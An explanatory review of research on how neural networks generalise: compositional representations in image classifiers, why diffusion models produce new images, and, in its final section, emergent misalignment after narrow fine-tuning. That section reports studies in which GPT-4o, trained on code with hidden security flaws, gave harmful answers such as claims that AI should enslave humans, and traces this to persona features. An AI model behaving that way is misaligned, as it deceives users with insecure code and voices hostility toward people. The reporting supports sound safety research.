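The simplest way for a network to handle a new combination is to represent each image as a sum, with one vector for each concept. For example, let red be (1, 0), blue (3, 0), square (0, 1) and circle (0.5, 3). A red square is then at (1, 1), a blue square at (3, 1) and a red circle at (1.5, 3). Those three images determine where the blue circle must be:

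```
blue circle = red circle + blue square − red square
            = (1.5, 3) + (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (3.5, 3)
```

The four points are the corners of a parallelogram, so the blue circle lies outside the convex hull of the other three. The weights 1, 1 and −1 add up to 1, as in a weighted average, but one of them is negative. The affine hull is the set of all points that can be produced with weights that add up to 1, including negative ones. The blue circle requires extrapolation by the convex-hull definition, even though its position is known exactly.

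Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, apply similar arithmetic to probabilities. They assume that each concept contributes a separate term to the logarithm of an image's density. For an image x it follows that

```
p(x | blue circle) ∝ p(x | red circle) · p(x | blue square) / p(x | red square)
```

They train a classifier with this structure, adjust it for the missing combinations, and prove that it generalises to combinations within certain affine hulls of those in the training data.

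Other proofs concern the images themselves. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning by Analogy*, describe earlier work by Lachapelle, Wiedemer and others, which assumes that an image is a sum of one contribution per concept:

```
x = g₁(z₁) + g₂(z₂) + … + g_k(z_k)
```

If images are formed by adding together the pixel values of separate objects, a model of the same form that fits the training images is, under suitable conditions, also correct on new combinations. But addition cannot describe one object hiding another. Later work added polynomial terms for interactions, but Kong and colleagues still consider this approach too restrictive for real images.

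### When the parts interact

A training set has three images. The red square is labelled 0, and the red circle and the blue square are each labelled 1. At least two rules fit all three labels. One counts how many of two properties, blue and circular, an image has, so it labels a blue circle 2. The other is exclusive-or, which returns 1 if an image has exactly one of the two properties and 0 otherwise, so it labels a blue circle 0.

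Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, worked out how kernel models, the similarity-based approximation to very wide networks, extend such examples. The theory assumes that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many concept values they share. For a colour and a shape that occurred together in training, the output then has the form

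```
f(colour, shape) = f₁(colour) + f₂(shape) + f₁₂(colour, shape)
```

The last term lets the model fit any training labels, including exclusive-or on all four cells. For an unseen pair this term is absent, so the output is f₁ + f₂. The model can therefore learn the counting rule from part of the grid but has no general way to learn exclusive-or. Its output for the blue circle is predictable and would not change with retraining, but it may be wrong under exclusive-or.

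Predictions can also be wrong under the counting rule. Suppose identical images have similarity 1, images that share one value have similarity 0.4, and images that share none have similarity 0. The exact fit with the smallest weights predicts 1.18 for the blue circle instead of 2, because f₁₂ fits part of each training label but contributes nothing to the prediction for the new pair. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak.

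With three or more concepts, the model can also use any group of values that occurred together in training. Suppose a third input determines whether the colour or the shape decides the label. The model can then handle a new pair of colour and shape, as long as each colour and each shape has occurred with both values of the third input. It still cannot learn from A = B and B = C that A = C, because that answer depends on a pair it has never encountered. Lippl and Stachenfeld found that deep image classifiers followed the theory on tasks that kernel models can solve. This is weaker evidence about tasks that kernel models cannot solve, since the theorem does not apply to a network that learns its own representation.

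Kong and colleagues derive a similar condition for generating images. They describe an image as a hierarchy of parts, each depending on a few others. A model can generate a new combination if, for every part, the values it depends on fall within the range covered by some training combination. Different parts can rely on different training combinations. For example, a model that has never seen a peacock eating rice can learn how a beak picks up rice from a picture of a chicken, and what the tail looks like from an ordinary picture of a peacock. Exclusive-or cannot be broken into smaller parts like these, because its answer depends directly on the colour and shape together.

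Interactions can sometimes be worked out without any example of the combination. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, consider data in which only one factor is active at a time, such as the effects of single drugs, and try to predict the effect of several together. A simple version of their model is

```
Y = g(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + noise)
```

Suppose each drug alone raises the sum inside g by 2, so both together raise it by 4. If the noise sometimes adds another 2 to a patient who took one drug, the single-drug data already show how g behaves at 4. The method requires the noise to be inside g and the output to always rise, or always fall, as the noise increases. If the noise were added outside g, the single-drug data would not generally determine the interaction.

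### Training on part of the grid

Uselis and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-50 image classifiers from scratch to name two concepts in each image, such as a digit and its colour. In the basic test, each concept had three values and the training set included six of the nine combinations. The networks were almost perfect on these six, but accuracy on the other three was typically 27% to 95% lower. For digits the drop was about 78%. In every dataset, accuracy fell much less for at least one concept, such as orientation in one collection of shapes, where the drop was only 3%. The researchers selected the version of each network that did best on the unseen combinations, so results would probably be worse in ordinary practice.

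They then increased the number of training images up to fourfold without adding combinations, and accuracy still fell by 60% to 80%. In this test each value occurred in only one combination. If every 3 is red and every 5 is green, the digit and colour labels carry the same information, and a network cannot learn to tell them apart by training on more red 3s. A network that infers the digit from the colour will get the digit wrong in every unseen combination. The result is good evidence that repeating the same combinations doesn't help, but weaker evidence about ordinary data collection, where a larger dataset usually contains new combinations.

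Guessing the digit from the colour is a less useful shortcut when each colour appears with more digits in training. If each colour occurs equally often with m digits, the guess is right for only one training image in m. Accuracy on unseen combinations rose when Uselis and colleagues included more combinations per value in training. It also rose when they gave each concept more values, keeping the number of images fixed and leaving out one combination per value.

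The networks' representations changed as well. The researchers measured how close each combination's representations were to a sum of parts, one for each value. They averaged the representations of all images with a given value, added up the averages for each combination, and calculated R², the share of variance that these sums explained. They included the combinations missing from training.

| Share of combinations in training | Representations | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
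|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Often fail to distinguish the values | About chance |
| 25% to 75% | Distinguish the values, partly additive | 60% to 80% |
| Above 75% | Strongly additive, R² above 0.8 | Above 90% on most datasets |

If the representations are exact sums of concept vectors, far fewer combinations are enough to train a classifier on top of them. Uselis and colleagues prove that, for two concepts, two combinations per value suffice. With ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 of the 100 possible combinations. With n values per concept there are 2n concept vectors, but adding the same vector to every colour vector and subtracting it from every shape vector leaves every sum unchanged, so only 2n − 1 independent vectors need to be found. The 2n training combinations can supply these if they link all the values together, but not if, say, half the colours occur only with half the shapes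 and the other colours only with the other shapes.

The proof also requires the concept vectors to span 2n − 1 dimensions, which fails if the vectors for ten sizes lie along a single line. More importantly, it assumes the network's representations are already sums of concept vectors. In the experiments, networks trained from scratch became strongly additive only after training on most of the grid.

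### Does generalisation require this structure?

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, ask what must be true of a network that already generalises perfectly. They hold its embeddings fixed and train a linear classifier for each concept, using gradient descent and cross-entropy loss on part of the grid. They set three requirements:

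- Divisibility: for every combination of values, some region of the embedding space receives exactly those labels.
- Transferability: the classifiers label the whole grid correctly, whichever permitted training set they learn from.
- Stability: classifiers trained on different permitted sets assign the same probabilities to every input.

For k concepts with two values each, they prove that these requirements force the embeddings to be sums of one vector per concept, and that changing one concept must shift the embedding perpendicular to the shift from changing any other. This holds whether the permitted training sets are those with 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, just over half the total, or those with k + 1, made up of one combination and the k that differ from it in a single concept. The converse also holds, so with ten such concepts and this geometry, 11 combinations chosen in the second way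 are enough to classify all 1,024.

The proof uses the fact that, when a linear boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent with cross-entropy approaches the boundary with the widest margin. If a training set of k + 1 cells contains only one blue image, that image must lie on the edge of the margin. Every image in the grid is the only one of its colour in some permitted set, and stability makes the boundary the same for all the sets. All the images are therefore the same distance from the boundary, with blue on one side and red on the other.

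The widest-margin boundary is also perpendicular to the shortest line from the lone blue image to the region spanned by the red ones. The proof shows that this line ends at the red image that matches the blue one in everything but colour. Changing the colour therefore always shifts the embedding by the same vector, so each embedding is a sum of vectors, one for each attribute. Changing the shape does not affect an image's distance from the colour boundary, so the shift it causes must be perpendicular to the shift caused by changing the colour.

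### How much depends on stability

Stability is a much stronger demand than correct labels. In the earlier example, changing red to blue shifts the embedding by (2, 0), and changing a square to a circle shifts it by (0.5, 2). The angle between these shifts is 76°, so they are not perpendicular. A permitted training set contains three of the four images. For all four possible sets, the widest-margin classifiers label the missing image correctly for both colour and shape. But the colour boundary depends on which image is missing:

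| Missing image | Colour boundary |
|---|---|
| Red circle | Vertical line at 2 |
| Blue square | Vertical line at 2.5 |
| Red square or blue circle | Tilted line |

These embeddings satisfy divisibility and transferability even though their directions aren't perpendicular. They don't have to be exact sums either, because moving the blue circle a short distance would leave all the labels correct. But transferability can fail if the angle is too far from 90°. If the circle vector were (1.5, 3), the angle would be 53° and the red circle would be at (2.5, 3). A classifier trained on the other three images would put the colour boundary at 2 and label the red circle blue.

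Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation. They argue that without it, boundaries may run arbitrarily close to the data, and retraining on another part of the grid could divide the space quite differently. That is a good reason to want classifiers that agree approximately, but the theorem does not show how close to additive and perpendicular the embeddings must be when agreement is only approximate. "Requires" in the paper's title is therefore too strong if generalisation just means labelling new combinations correctly. The theorem also assumes that the network is fixed and that the classifier could be trained on many different datasets, whereas developers usually train a network once, on a single dataset.

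### Measurements on pretrained models

The 2026 paper also measures how closely existing models match the predicted geometry. It covers CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. The test images show animals or simple objects in controlled combinations of properties such as colour, size and position. After adjustments to remove irrelevant information and stop a few directions from dominating, sums of concept vectors explained 40% to 60% of the variance. The random baselines explained 12% to 42%, and every model did better than the baseline for the same dataset.

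To check whether the directions were perpendicular, the researchers averaged the absolute cosine of the angle between directions for different concepts, which is 0 when they are perpendicular. The average was between 0.09 and 0.12 for the pretrained models and 0.32 for an untrained one, so training seems to bring the directions closer to perpendicular. But a low cosine is not remarkable in itself, because independent random directions in 768 dimensions, a common embedding size among these models, would average about 0.03.

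When the researchers trained linear classifiers on 10% of the grid, models with more additive embeddings were more accurate on unseen combinations. This supports a link between additivity and accuracy, but it doesn't rule out that both come from a model being better in general.

### Five thousand image classifiers

New combinations differ in how new they are. If images are described by three concepts, a test image may combine three values that never occurred together in training, although each pair of them did, or some of the pairs may be new too. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 image classifiers to measure the effect of this difference (*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, 2025). For each test image, they count the values it shares with the most similar training image, and their index c is the lowest of these counts.

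When c was 0, which meant test images could contain entirely new values, no model generalised properly. Accuracy mostly rose with c and was almost perfect when all the test combinations had occurred in training. On two of the six datasets, most models were close to 100% accurate when c was 2 or more, but did poorly when it was 1. Earlier studies had used different values of c, so some of their results may conflict because their tests were not equally difficult. The pattern also fits Lippl and Stachenfeld's theory, in which a model can reuse any group of values that occurred together in training.

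A network that uses the same weights for every concept can mix the concepts up. Camposampiero and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-18 with two alternatives, one with a separate first layer for each concept and one with a separate network for each. They counted a prediction as correct only if it got every concept right.

| Dataset | Shared network | Separate first layers | Separate networks |
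|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |
| I-RAVEN | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
| Cars3D | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| CLEVR | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |

Separate first layers increased the number of weights by only 6% to 16%, while separate networks increased it by 300% to 600%. Both designs need labels for every concept. The scoring makes the figures look low, since a classifier that is right about each of five concepts 90% of the time would get all five right only 59% of the time if its errors were independent. The gains are still large, and they show that how a network shares its weights matters as well as the variety of the data.

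In the study by Camposampiero and colleagues, networks pretrained on ImageNet generally did worse than networks trained from scratch, but in the 2025 study by Uselis and colleagues, pretrained models did better. This may be because Camposampiero and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained networks, while Uselis and colleagues left theirs unchanged and trained small classifiers on top. Fine-tuning on part of the grid may damage structure learned in pretraining.

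### Compositional representations without compositional generalisation

Adding up word vectors cannot represent a sentence properly, because "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same sum. One remedy is to combine each word with its role before adding. The tensor product ⊗ does this by multiplying every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector:

```
sentence = W( cats ⊗ subject + chase ⊗ verb + dogs ⊗ object ) + b
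```

Here W and b convert the result to the size of the network's representation. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, fitted formulas of this kind to the representations in small networks and seven large language models. When they replaced the real representations with the formulas' output, the networks' behaviour usually changed little. They also edited GPT-OSS's internal representation of a sentence, for example by moving "clever" from the object to the subject, and the model answered as if it had been given the edited sentence. Across 31 kinds of edit, 90% worked on average.

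The formula even predicted representations for word-role pairs that the researchers had left out when fitting it. In almost all cases, it did better than would be possible if each pair had its own unrelated vector. Yet McCoy and colleagues note that many earlier studies found neural networks poor at handling new combinations. In one, by Kim and Linzen, networks whose training data contained "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made errors when it was the object.

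The two findings concern different kinds of novelty. McCoy and colleagues withheld pairs only from the formula; the network had learned from data that included them. They suggest that a network may develop compositional representations only for the combinations it has encountered. They illustrate this with word2vec, an older method that stores a separate vector for each word. In word2vec, king − man + woman roughly equals queen. But if "queen" had never occurred in the training text, training would not have moved its vector to the right place.

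This is a thought experiment, and McCoy and colleagues leave open whether it applies to networks more complex than a lookup table. The 2025 image experiments offer some support, because they measured the representations of combinations the networks had never seen. Those representations were far from additive when the training data covered little of the grid, and became strongly additive only when the data covered most of it. Separating the concepts may not be enough either. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) cites work by Montero and colleagues in which models represented each concept separately but still failed on new combinations when the concepts interacted.

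## How diffusion models make images unlike their training images

Image generators have to produce new combinations of concepts. Diffusion models, the dominant kind, often produce realistic images that resemble none of their training images. This is surprising because a model that reached the known optimum of its training loss could only copy its training images.

### From noise to an image

To train a diffusion model, developers take a training image x, which is a list of pixel values, and add random noise:

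```
y = x + σ·z
```

Here z is a draw from a standard Gaussian, with one entry per pixel value. The noise level σ ranges from barely visible to strong enough to hide the image. The network, called a denoiser, takes y and outputs an estimate D(y) of the clean image x. Training lowers the squared error ‖D(y) − x‖², averaged over many images and noise levels.

Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one. The output with the smallest expected error is their average, weighted by how probable each one is given y. This average also gives the score, which is the gradient of the log density of noisy images and points towards more probable ones:

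```
score(y) = ∇ log p_σ(y) = ( average clean image given y − y ) / σ²
```

To generate an image, one starts from pure noise at a large σ and lowers the noise level in steps. A step from σ to a smaller σ′ is

```
y_new = D(y) + (σ′/σ)·( y − D(y) )
```

Each step moves the picture towards the denoiser's current estimate. This version of the method adds no fresh noise between steps, so the starting noise determines the final image.

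### The optimum copies the training images

For a finite training set x₁ to x_N, the denoiser that exactly minimises the training loss is a weighted average of the training images:

```
D(y) = w₁x₁ + … + w_N x_N,   with wᵢ ∝ exp( −‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ² )
```

The weights add up to 1, and training images closer to y get more weight. Suppose images have a single pixel and the training set contains only −1 and +1. At σ = 1, a noisy value of 0.2 gives weights of 0.4 on −1 and 0.6 on +1, so the estimate is about 0.2 and the value hardly moves when σ falls to 0.3. The weight on +1 is then 0.99 and the estimate is 0.98. Lowering σ to 0.1 moves the value to 0.72, and lowering it to 0 moves the value to 1, which is a training image.

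A diffusion model that minimised its training loss perfectly would only reproduce its training images. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe this as positive feedback. The closer the picture comes to one training image, the more weight that image gets, and the more strongly the next step moves the picture towards it. A model that makes new images has therefore missed the optimum of the training loss. Its images can still fit the distribution that the training images came from, because the best denoiser for that whole distribution would generate new samples from it.

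Generating a new image also takes the denoiser outside its training data. Adding noise with standard deviation σ to a d-dimensional training image moves it about σ√d from the original. If we add the same amount of noise to a very different image, the result is further than σ√d from every training image. At low noise levels, the training loss puts almost no weight on such inputs, so the denoiser's output for them depends on its inductive bias.

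### Patches instead of whole images

Kamb and Ganguli identify two biases that stop a convolutional network from reaching the optimum. Such a network computes each output pixel from a limited window of the input, and it uses the same weights at every position. They worked out the best denoiser that satisfies both restrictions. For the pixel at position u, it is

```
D(y) at u = sum over training patches p of  w_p · (centre pixel of p)
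w_p ∝ exp( −‖patch of y around u − p‖² / 2σ² )
```

The formula is the same weighted average as before, except that each pixel now has its own weights and the sum runs over every window-sized patch from every position in every training image. Two distant pixels can therefore move towards patches from different training images, so the result is a mosaic of those patches.

If the network treats all positions alike but receives the whole image, it can at best copy training images shifted to new positions. If it receives only a window of the image but can tell positions apart, it can combine patches from different training images, but each patch must stay in its original position.

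Kamb and Ganguli proved that if the generation process converges, every pixel of the final image equals the centre pixel of the training patch most similar to that pixel's surroundings. Suppose the training set has one all-black and one all-white image, and the window is 3 by 3 pixels. Every pixel in a generated image must then be black or white and match the majority of its window. Vertical stripes two or more pixels wide meet this condition. On a grid of 32 by 32 pixels whose edges wrap around, such stripes alone allow nearly 4.9 million images, only two of which are in the training set.

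### Comparing the theory with trained networks

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the resulting images pixel by pixel, using 100 noise inputs per network. Each network was either a small ResNet, whose windows are at most 17 pixels wide, or a U-Net, which shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it again, so its window can cover the whole image. The table gives the median r², where 1 is a perfect match, for the formula and for the denoiser that copies training images.

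| Training images | ResNet, patch theory | ResNet, copying | U-Net, patch theory | U-Net, copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| CelebA faces | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

Position mattered only for the U-Net trained on faces. The version of the theory that keeps patches in their original places fitted this network better, probably because eyes and mouths appear in similar places in every picture.

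The theory predicts individual images that resemble no training image, which is much stronger evidence than a match in average quality. But it can't do this from the training data alone, because Kamb and Ganguli had to measure the window size at each noise level from the trained network. The window that best describes a network shrinks as the noise decreases, down to 3 by 3 pixels in the last steps. The match between predicted and generated images also depended on how many steps the network took. With 20 steps instead of 150, the r² for the U-Net on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.90 to 0.82, and they have no explanation for this.

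The theory also reproduces a well-known fault of image generators. The networks trained on clothing sometimes produced trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves, and the formula produced the same errors from the same noise. In the later steps, the window is less than about five pixels wide, so a leg can form on one side regardless of how many are forming elsewhere. Coordination between distant parts has to build up over many steps. Neogi and Iqbal (2026) found in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory* that the statistical dependence between two points grows during generation much as a simple model of Brownian motion predicts, both in a toy example and on MNIST.

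Many image generators also contain attention layers, which violate the theory's main assumption by letting every part of the image influence every other part. For a U-Net with attention trained on CIFAR-10, the median r² between the theory's predictions and the network's images was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for copying. Most often, the network's image looked like a coherent object cut out of the mosaic that the theory predicted. The theory does not explain how attention does this.

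### Where the locality comes from

The theory attributes the small windows to the convolutional architecture. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, attribute them to the images instead. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so they are the most useful for estimating a pixel's clean value. They showed that even the best linear denoiser, which has no convolutions, relies mainly on nearby pixels. A formula based on these correlations matched a trained network better than earlier formulas.

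An experiment by Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) suggests that the architecture matters too. They rearranged the pixels of 100,000 face images, using the same random rearrangement for every image, and trained a denoiser on the result. The best possible denoiser would do as well on the rearranged faces as on the originals, since it could undo the rearrangement first. So would the best linear denoiser, because the correlations between pixels are the same apart from their positions. But the trained network did substantially worse than one trained on the original faces.

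Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, trained U-Nets with different architectures on the same 1,000 faces and generated images from the same noise. With four stages of shrinking, the network mostly copied training images. With three it produced new and fairly realistic faces, and with two the faces were badly distorted. Reducing the number of channels, which limits how many features each layer computes, made the faces blurry without changing the window size, so window size is not the only part of the architecture that matters. They conclude that a diffusion model works well only if its architecture's bias suits the images.

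These explanations are compatible if the correlations make nearby pixels useful and the architecture determines how well the network can use them. Later formulas combine both ideas. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) replaced hard-edged windows with gradual weights fitted to a trained network's outputs. This made the formula's images more similar to the network's on three image collections, but the formula is a less independent prediction because it was fitted to the network.

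### Discrete diffusion

Some diffusion models work with symbols from a fixed vocabulary instead of continuous pixel values. Training then corrupts an example by replacing some symbols with random ones. Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, proved that the exact optimum copies training examples here too, and that restricting the network to local windows and treating all positions alike again leads to a patch formula. The weight of each training patch is now

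```
w_p ∝ e^(−β·h),   with β = ln( 1 + αK / (1 − α) )
```

Here h is the number of positions where the patch differs from the noisy window, K is the vocabulary size, and α is the probability that a symbol has not been corrupted. With K = 8 and α = 0.5, β is ln 9, so each additional mismatch divides a patch's weight by nine.

Bechara and colleagues tested the formula on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with eight possible symbols per position. The formula and the trained network agreed on the most likely symbol 92% of the time with 3 by 3 windows, 89% with 5 by 5 and 82% with 7 by 7. Larger windows have far more possible contents (about 10⁴⁴ for 7 by 7), so the training patches cover a smaller share of them. Agreement improved with more training images.

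In masked diffusion, which researchers also use for text, training hides symbols instead of replacing them. The exact optimum depends only on training patches that match every visible symbol, and it is undefined if there are none. A trained network still returns an output in that case. Even where matching patches existed, a softer formula that gives some weight to imperfect matches predicted the network's output better than the exact optimum did in eight of nine reported settings. However, this formula is a heuristic, and Bechara and colleagues fitted its parameter β to the network.

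### Two networks trained on different faces

A network that departs from the optimum could do so differently in every training run. Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested this by training pairs of denoisers on non-overlapping sets of 80-by-80-pixel face images, with near-duplicates removed. They then generated an image from each network, starting from the same noise.

| Images in each set | Images generated from the same noise |
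|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Each network nearly copies one of its own training images |
| 1,000 | Each image resembles a training image but is distorted in places |
| 100,000 | The two networks generate nearly the same new face |

With 100,000 images, the two generated faces were usually much more similar to each other than to any image in either training set. A different architecture gave the same result on photographs of bedrooms, with 20,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in each set. The number of images needed for this result depends on the resolution, the network and the kind of picture.

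Comparing the faces generated by the two networks directly tests whether the outputs are arbitrary. If the random starting weights or the particular choice of training faces determined the new face, the two networks would generate different ones. Comparing the average quality of their images could not show this, since two networks can produce equally realistic but unrelated faces. The networks did not always agree, and in one published example they diverged halfway through and ended with different faces.

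Disagreement between networks is harder to interpret than agreement. Networks that copy different training sets produce different images because their data differ, even if the data fully determine each output. The test can therefore rule out arbitrary outputs more easily than it can show that outputs are arbitrary.

### What the agreement depends on

Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, found that much of the agreement between models trained on different images comes from the average image and the covariances between pixels. They trained a convolutional network and a transformer on each of two separate sets of 30,000 faces, and all four networks generated similar images from the same noise. A linear denoiser, which uses only the average and covariances, generated similar images too. In effect, it rescales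 the starting noise along each direction to match the spread of the training images, then adds the average image.

Two large random samples of faces have almost the same average and covariances, so the linear denoisers for the two sets agree almost perfectly. When Wang and colleagues divided the images so that these statistics differed, the networks trained on the two sets agreed much less. Part of the agreement between networks is therefore about coarse features such as overall shading, which makes it weaker evidence that they have learned the same fine details.

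The comparison also relies on the starting noise in a diffusion model being laid out on the same pixel grid as the final image. Older generators, such as generative adversarial networks, start from a list of random numbers with no fixed relation to the pixels. Rotating the space of these numbers changes which image each list produces, but not the overall distribution of images. Two such generators could therefore be equally good and still produce different images from every input.

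Networks that produce matching outputs can still make the same error. Kadkhodaie and colleagues looked for such an error by training a denoiser on 100,000 artificial pictures of disks that varied in only five ways, including position and size. When the noise is weak, the best denoiser keeps changes along those five directions and removes everything else. The trained network kept those changes but also left some noise, in wavy patterns along the disk's edge and across the background. On another class of artificial images, with smooth regions and smooth edges, its error fell at nearly the best possible rate as the noise decreased. The same bias can therefore be almost ideal for one kind of image and wrong for another. Nobody knows the best denoiser for photographs, so matching outputs and realistic images are only indirect evidence that a network is close to it.

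### Why copying begins late in training

Restricted windows cannot fully explain why diffusion models generate new images, because the U-Nets that generated new faces after training on 100,000 images copied their training images when trained on only 100. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) showed in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that the length of training also matters. They trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale faces of 32 by 32 pixels, and regularly generated 10,000 images during training to check for copies. They counted an image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

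Image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, however many faces the training set contained. The model began to copy training images only after about 300 steps per image, which is 300,000 steps for 1,000 faces and almost 10 million for 32,768. Stopping training between these two points gives good images without copies. By these figures, with fewer than about 330 faces, copying would begin before the images became good.

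Repetition alone does not explain why copying begins later for larger training sets. It could have explained the delay when each step used a batch of 512 images, because for all but the smallest sets, copying began after the network had processed each face about 150,000 times. Bonnaire and colleagues therefore also ran training with every image in every step, so that after a given number of steps, each image had appeared equally often whatever the size of the set. Copying still began later for larger sets.

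Bonnaire and colleagues propose that the score for a finite training set has a smooth part and an irregular part. The smooth part is close to the score of the whole distribution of faces and hardly depends on which faces are in the training set. The irregular part contains the sharp changes near individual training images that lead to copying. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first, and the irregular part takes longer to learn when there are more images. They derived the same two timescales mathematically for a simplified network that was fitted to Gaussian data and whose random first-layer weights stayed fixed during training.

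Wider networks reached both stages sooner, in proportion to their width. In theory, a large enough training set prevents copying however long training lasts, because a network of a given size can no longer represent the irregular part. The experiments on faces used networks with 1 to 16 million parameters, trained by stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one. With Adam, the optimiser that most developers use, the two stages also appeared on artificial data, but after far fewer steps. The figure of 300 steps per image therefore does not apply to commercial systems. Bonnaire and colleagues cite earlier studies in which large generators such as Stable Diffusion reproduced some of their training images.

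## How fine-tuning on narrow data changes behaviour elsewhere

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of new examples. Nobody can list everything in a large language model's pretraining data, the text it first learned from, so it is hard to tell whether a question lies outside it. Fine-tuning makes generalisation easier to study because researchers can read a few thousand new examples in full, keep them to one topic, and then question the model about other topics. These questions may be ordinary, but they are off-distribution relative to the new data. The original model serves as a control, so if the fine-tuned model answers differently, the further training caused the change.

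### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new programming requests, but its behaviour also changed on other topics. When it was asked eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or malicious. Some included the claim that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. After the same fine-tuning, the rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

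The rate depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues had selected those eight, and the rate was only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance, as Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code in conversations where the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the misalignment depends on the intent the answers imply. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did comply, but showed no comparable misalignment on other questions. The insecure-code models mostly still refused such requests, so they had not simply lost their safety training. A model with no training as an assistant also became misaligned after training on insecure code.

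### Outdated bird names

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also change a model's behaviour elsewhere. In *Weird Generalization* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned models on outdated names of birds, and the models then answered other questions as if they lived in the nineteenth century. This is understandable, because someone who uses those names probably lived then, but it produces a wrong answer if a user asks what year it is. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) counts six such datasets in the earlier paper, with effects that include a pro-Israel slant. The effects did not always recur in repeated training runs, so chance plays some part.

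*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case at OpenAI. Training rewarded a model for using metaphors about creatures when its instructions called for a nerdy personality. The habit spread to other personalities, and the model mentioned goblins in conversations where they were out of place.

### A trait the model already represents

Many changes to the weights would fit the narrow data equally well, including one that only makes the model write insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) proposes that training makes a broader change. Pretraining text contains the words of many kinds of people and fictional characters, so a model may learn to represent many personas, some of them malicious. Strengthening a malicious persona makes insecure code more likely, which lowers the training loss,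 but it also changes answers on every other topic that persona influences.

A toy calculation shows why gradient descent might do this. Suppose the log-odds of a bad answer start at −4 on every topic, a probability of 1.8%. Training can change two numbers that both start at zero: c, which affects only code, and p, the strength of a persona that affects all topics.

```
log-odds on code     = −4 + a·p + c
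log-odds on medicine = −4 + a·p
```

Here a is how strongly the persona already influences answers. With c = 8 and p = 0, the probability of a bad answer would be 98% on code and still 1.8% on medicine. But the gradient for p is always a times the gradient for c, so p grows a times as fast. By the time code reaches 98%, the result for medicine depends on a:

| Influence of the persona, a | Bad answers on code | Bad answers on medicine |
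|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 8% |
| 1 | 98% | 50% |
| 3 | 98% | 96% |

The training data are the same in every row. The spread to medicine depends on what the model had learned before.

### Evidence from activations

Wang and colleagues looked for such personas inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most. In ordinary text, the feature with the strongest effect on misalignment was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The rise in this feature's activation separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned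 one, across many training topics.

Reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a score for each answer, also produced broad misalignment. Because a score carries far less information than a written example, this result suggests that the model already had a representation of the broader trait.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

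Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf identified directions in the model's activations that contribute to misaligned answers. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answers after describing the speaker as reckless and again after describing the speaker as careful, and recorded how the activations differed. The differences in four unrelated domains, including code and sports, lay largely in the same few directions. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the identified directions to the original model's activations made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

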